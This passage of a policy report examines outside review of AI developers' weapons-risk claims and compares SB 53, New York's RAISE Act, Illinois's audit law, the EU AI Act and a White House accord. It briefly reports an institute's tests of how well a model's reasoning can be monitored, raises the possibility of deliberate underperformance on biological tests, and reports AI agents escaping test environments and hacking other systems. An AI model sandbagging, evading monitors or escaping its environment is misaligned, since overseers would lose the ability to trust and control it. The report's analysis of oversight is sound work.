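Neither condition mentions weapons. If a model crossed CB-2 but couldn't automate AI research, Anthropic could publish a heavily redacted report about it without asking any outsider to check the full version. This gap is odd because biological findings involve the most sensitive evidence and will probably need the most redaction.

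Anthropic can still commission a review voluntarily, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust can order a review of all or part of a report. However, the trust can choose a private review, which would inform the trustees but not the public. According to The Next Web, the trust hadn't asked for a review of the August 2026 report, even though Anthropic disclosed the gap in its classifiers in that report.

Anthropic describes outside review as an experiment and says it has no well-established organisations or procedures. That is a fair reason not to promise a full review of every report, but a weaker one for leaving biology out of the cases where outside review is compulsory, because SecureBio already has the expertise and METR's review has shown that the process can work.

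### Government institutes

Government institutes avoid some of these problems. They don't need fees from developers, and they can combine what they learn from testing a model with secret intelligence about who is trying to build weapons. But an institute that works by agreement still depends on the developer for access and time.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. The institute's results that OpenAI published concern how easily people can monitor the model's reasoning, not biology. When the institute told Astra to follow a constraint on what it wrote in its reasoning, the model complied in 93% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could also solve much harder mathematics problems without writing any reasoning. Both abilities could make it harder to notice a model that was deliberately doing badly on a biological test.

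The institute had limited time and couldn't finish testing Astra as an agent. On some long simulated tasks, up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing from the interface the institute was using. The institute therefore didn't test directly whether Astra could evade monitoring, and it made no claim about how well people could monitor the model overall.

A developer can also refuse outside review. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported on September 9 that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. Semafor didn't name the model or the institute, or give a reason for the decision. The refusal led to fears in Britain that only the US government would get to review the most advanced models.

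On the same day, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to a different institute, which had reviewed cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI, so it wasn't rejecting all outside scrutiny. It may have turned the British institute down for a good reason, such as security, timing or legal limits on what it could share, or because it expected an unwelcome result. Anthropic hasn't published its reason, so outsiders can't tell which.

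## What laws and governments require

An outside assessor usually needs the developer's permission to see anything private. Governments can change that, and several now have rules for the largest AI developers. Most of these rules require a company to publish a framework and follow it. Fewer let anyone outside the company check its claims about weapons, such as OpenAI's conclusion that GPT-6 Astra isn't Critical in biology.

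| Rule | When it applies | Largest penalty | Outsiders with a right to private evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation | The state, but only summaries of risks from internal use |
| New York, RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Much the same, though a state office can ask for more |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Audits from January 1, 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | An independent auditor |
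| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The European Commission and experts it appoints |
| White House accord | First deadline December 31, 2026 | None | An auditor the company hires, with no published minimum access |

### California's SB 53

California passed the first US law on the safety of the most advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) puts its main duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model, or started to, using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a company must:

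- publish a framework describing its capability thresholds, its safeguards and its use of outside assessors, and comply with it;
- summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, and their results, when it releases a new model;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally;
- report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger;
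- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people by giving "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It excludes information that people can get in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same one. This makes the law stricter on this point than frameworks that compare a model with whatever is already available.

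The law makes it easier to catch a company that publishes nothing. xAI broke a promise, but no law, when it released Grok 4 without a model card in 2025. A large developer that did the same today with a model above the computing threshold would be breaking the law. But readers still can't tell from the required summary whether the company's conclusion is right. The company must report how far it involved outside evaluators, though it doesn't have to involve any. It can also redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, if it describes what kind of material it removed and why, and keeps the full text for five years.

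An earlier version of the law would have required yearly outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The audits would have started in 2030 so that enough auditors could enter the field. The final law has no such requirement. Late changes listed in a California Legislature analysis also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and made the assessments of internal use confidential.

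For eleven months ending in April 2026, Anthropic's contractor platforms had no biological classifiers running for 50,000 people. This period overlapped with the first months of SB 53, but the lapse probably wasn't a reportable incident because nobody is known to have been hurt. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident generally involves actual harm, such as a death after someone steals a model's weights. The one exception is a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases the risk.

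Other parts of the law would have helped little. Anthropic's February 2026 report rated the risk from known weapons "very low" without accounting for the gap, but the ban on misleading statements exempts statements a company makes reasonably and in good faith. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose job involves the risk of critical safety incidents. The legislature had removed contractors from these protections, and the contractors were best placed to notice that the classifiers weren't running.

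SB 53 bars a company from punishing employees for telling the Attorney General that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger, and requires it to give them an anonymous way to raise the problem internally. An employee who has read the full threat models and the experts' individual scores could tell the state that a published finding was misleading. This is the most direct way SB 53 could expose a false claim about weapons, but it depends on an employee coming forward.

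The computing threshold may matter more than any of these details. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Models below that threshold aren't "frontier models" under SB 53, so the law doesn't require developers to publish risk assessments for them, however capable they are in biology. New York and Illinois use the same threshold.

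### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment brought the act close to California's law and cut the maximum fines from $10 million to $1 million and from $30 million to $3 million. The act no longer includes the outside audit that was in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

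The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, is still a little more demanding than SB 53. A framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, while SB 53 requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. Companies have 72 hours to report an incident. New York also created an office within its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules on reporting and publication. In principle, the office could ask for some of the information readers now lack, such as the share of traffic that a developer's classifiers cover.

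It is unclear whether New York's AI oversight office will have enough staff to do much with the answers. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported that the office was hiring its first full-time employee in September 2026, a little over three months before the RAISE Act takes effect. Large developers will pay the office's running costs. In November, the state's Attorney General announced a separate unit to enforce the law, according to *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026).

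The confidential reports that developers file with one state may also be useful to others. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests sharing them through a platform that financial regulators already use. That would let more officials look for mistakes, though the public would still see only anonymised totals.

On July 6, 2026, the governor of Illinois signed a law that requires a yearly audit, a requirement that California and New York had dropped. Dougherty (2026) called the yearly audit a first for the United States. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. The maximum fines match New York's, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

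Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the company can have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor gets everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. To protect its secrets, the company can make the auditor read documents on its premises and forbid copying or taking notes. The company must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

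The audit is mainly about compliance, but the auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, which ought to include checking whether safeguards run where the company says they do. The auditor checks compliance with a section of the law that also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who took the ban seriously would have to compare a published claim, such as "this model can't replace a world-leading specialist", with the evidence behind it. The law doesn't specify how thorough that comparison must be, so an accountancy firm might reasonably do no more than check signatures.

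### The European Union

Of these governments, only the EU can test a model itself. Its AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, so it should cover some models that the state laws do not.

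The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers. The AI Act lets the Commission ask for access to a model through the developer's interface or source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. Those experts could, for instance, run their own virology questions on a model or repeat the prediction tests that OpenAI uses to rule out Critical, and unlike SecureBio they wouldn't need the developer's invitation.

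Like any other tester, the Commission would find it easier to show that a model has a dangerous ability than that it lacks one. The public might learn only the outcome, because EU officials have to protect trade secrets and other confidential information.

Most developers handle the Act's general wording by following its Code of Practice, a voluntary document that gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply. A company that signs the safety chapter writes its own framework and sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. It must always consider four dangers, one of which is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It should also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless the model is at least as safe as one the company has already assessed or the company can't find suitable evaluators. The Code therefore goes further than California's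 law, which only requires companies to say whether outsiders took part.

The EU can also impose much larger fines than California. A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue could owe the EU up to $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, in response to SB 53 and the EU Code. It is the company's framework under California law and the public summary of the framework it prepared for the EU. The Preparedness Framework still describes OpenAI's own approach, including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements".

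| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own policy | Compliance with Californian and EU law |
| Main dangers | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
| Models covered | No fixed computing threshold | Models that the laws define as frontier or systemic-risk models |
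| Response to the highest level in biology | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Don't deploy while the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Oversight | OpenAI's leadership and a committee of the Foundation's board | The same committee, plus the board of OpenAI's Irish company for EU purposes |

The Preparedness Framework and the Frontier Governance Framework describe the dangerous levels in biology and chemistry in almost the same words, but OpenAI's promise to halt development at Critical appears only in the Preparedness Framework. The Frontier Governance Framework says that OpenAI "may" seek advice from outside experts, which does not commit it to doing so, although the fuller EU version could contain a firmer promise.

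This division matters because SB 53 penalises a company for breaking "its own frontier AI framework". If OpenAI broke the promise to halt, it could argue that the promise was never in the legally binding document. The Attorney General could reply that the law defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and that the Preparedness Framework fits this definition whatever OpenAI calls it. California could also argue that OpenAI had misled the public about how it manages risk. No court appears to have considered the question.

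OpenAI has ordinary reasons to keep two documents. The EU requires companies to consider manipulation, which the Preparedness Framework doesn't track, and the laws cover much smaller disasters than the framework does. The second document also requires OpenAI to reassess it every year, and in it OpenAI promises to publish important changes and the reasons for them within 30 days. For its most capable models, OpenAI will decide at least every six months whether to update the model reports it prepares under the EU Code.

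Still, anyone who wants to hold OpenAI to a promise about biological weapons now has to find out which document contains it, and the document with the stronger promise may be harder to enforce.

### The White House accord

The US government has so far relied on voluntary promises. On September 29, 2026, President Trump published an accord signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Its title refers to "Super Intelligence", the administration's term for AI in general. The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

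It originally had no deadlines. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies agreed to some in December, and that SpaceX, which owns xAI, took its place on the list.

- **By December 31, 2026:** form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls.
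- **By January 31, 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, three of the six companies, already have safety teams, so the auditors are the main change for them. How much the auditors can establish depends on terms that are still open. Stan notes that they have no deadline for finishing. None of the dated commitments entitles them to see a helpful-only model or the evidence behind a finding about weapons, or requires a company to publish the auditors' conclusions. The companies have to hire the auditors a month before the standards are due, so the auditors may have little to audit against at first.

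Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. For now, a company that misses a deadline risks only embarrassment and the administration's displeasure, though that displeasure may matter a lot to companies that want government contracts.

Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals that would go much further, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). They are Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. None was law as of December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company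 released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, the measure that would do the most to let outsiders check claims about biological weapons. Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start.

### Accusations so far

The best-known accusation under SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect and concerned cyberattacks. In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity. The group argued that the Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place.

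OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only when a model with High cyber capability could also work by itself for long periods, but acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. An outsider could make the accusation because OpenAI had published both the promise and an account of what it did, but the dispute was about how to interpret a promise that OpenAI had written itself.

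No state appears to have brought a public case against a developer for breaking its framework. In California, only the Attorney General can sue over such a breach, and New York's law rules out private suits, so the Midas Project could not itself sue OpenAI.

The EU may act sooner. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly within the month, after both companies disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the exemption might also cover some work on unreleased models with dangerous biological abilities, including the versions that don't refuse harmful requests, which would be most useful to a thief.

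### Why vague promises are the safest

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own frameworks gives them a reason to promise less. For example, two developers' biological classifiers might both fail on a platform for contractors, with the same danger to their users. The developer that promised to run classifiers on all traffic has clearly broken its framework, but the one that promised only "appropriate safeguards" can argue that it hasn't.

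The more checkable promises a company makes, the likelier it is to break one. If it makes ten, and each has a 5% chance of failing in a given year, the chance of at least one violation is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

A company with only one such promise would have a 5% chance. Lawyers who see these odds will advise their clients to write "may" and "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues already found these phrases in 2025, before any of these laws took effect.

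The size of the fines suggests that this problem shouldn't be exaggerated. At $1 million per violation, the ten promises would cost the company at most about $500,000 a year on average, which is trivial for a developer with billions in revenue. Being publicly found to have broken a safety law would probably do much more harm, since it could affect customers, investors and relations with governments. Companies also have some reasons to be specific. A clear framework helps their own staff, and SB 53 at least requires them to describe how they set and assess thresholds.

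A company can also change a promise that has become inconvenient. SB 53 requires it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but nobody has to approve the change. Any developer could therefore lawfully withdraw a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, and then release the model that would have triggered the pause. The public would find out, which is an improvement on the unexplained changes some companies made earlier, but possibly only after the release.

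The usual objection to governments writing the thresholds themselves is that any fixed rule would soon be out of date, and the history of these frameworks strongly supports it. By mid-2025, models had saturated several tests that looked demanding in 2023. A law that had defined a dangerous model by its score on one of those tests would now cover almost every good model, or would have pushed companies to train models that failed the test. The 10²⁶ threshold is an even better example, because it is a fixed rule, and by the end of SB 53's first year it did not cover some of the most capable models.

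From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, but the legislature would still have to pass them. New York's office can add reporting duties more quickly because it doesn't need a new law.

The objection that rules become outdated as models improve applies much less to rules about access and disclosure. The right to see an unredacted report remains useful, as does a duty to disclose how many questions a test contained, who disagreed with a decision, or what share of traffic a filter covered. Illinois and the EU have taken this approach in different ways, by giving an auditor or a regulator the right to see evidence without fixing in advance which test matters. These rules don't remove the incentive to write vague promises, and an auditor in Illinois will still have to judge a company largely against its own words. But a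 vague framework protects a developer less when someone outside the company can see the evidence, because the ban on misleading statements applies even to a developer that promised almost nothing.
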